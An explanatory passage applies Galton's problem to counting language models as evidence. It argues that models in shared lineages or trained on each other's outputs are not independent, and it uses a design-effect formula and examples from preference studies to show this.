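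Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1889, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since neighbouring societies might have copied a custom or inherited it from a common source.

Suppose ten language models, five fine-tuned from one base model and five from another, all turn out to have coherent preferences. If each model had an independent 50 per cent chance of being coherent, this would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. If every model inherits the trait from its base model, the ten models amount to only two independent observations, and the result would happen by luck one time in four.

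Inheritance is usually partial. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent cases when n models come in lineages of m members, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same lineage:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the ten models, this gives 10 if ρ is 0, about 3.3 if it is 0.5, and 2 if it is 1. If both base models learned from the same text or from one teacher's outputs, even 2 is too high.

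Counting pairs exaggerates the evidence further. Ten models in two lineages of five make 45 pairs, and 20 of those are within a lineage. If the descendants hadn't changed from their base models, the other 25 would each repeat the same comparison between the two base models. Likewise, the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested make 190 pairs but come from ten providers.

*Utility Engineering* lists 33 chat models from seven developers, and 23 of them belong to two families, Llama and Qwen. Models in a family need not descend from the same weights, but they share much of their data and training methods. Models in different families can also be related, because developers train on rivals' outputs, and subliminal learning shows that a preference can pass through text that never mentions it. Records of model ancestry would help to estimate how many of these models are independent, but they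 often omit the models whose outputs were used in training.

Two models may agree on which of two cities is larger simply because both are right. Agreement on an arbitrary preference more strongly suggests a shared source, much as the same spelling mistake in two essays suggests copying. For example, Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid tasks from the real estate business, a preference with no obvious basis in their training objectives.

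Related models are still useful for studying differences, because whatever they share can't explain why one is more coherent than the other. Comparing GPT-5.4 nano with and without reasoning covers only one lineage, but it rules out ancestry as the cause of the 33-point gain.
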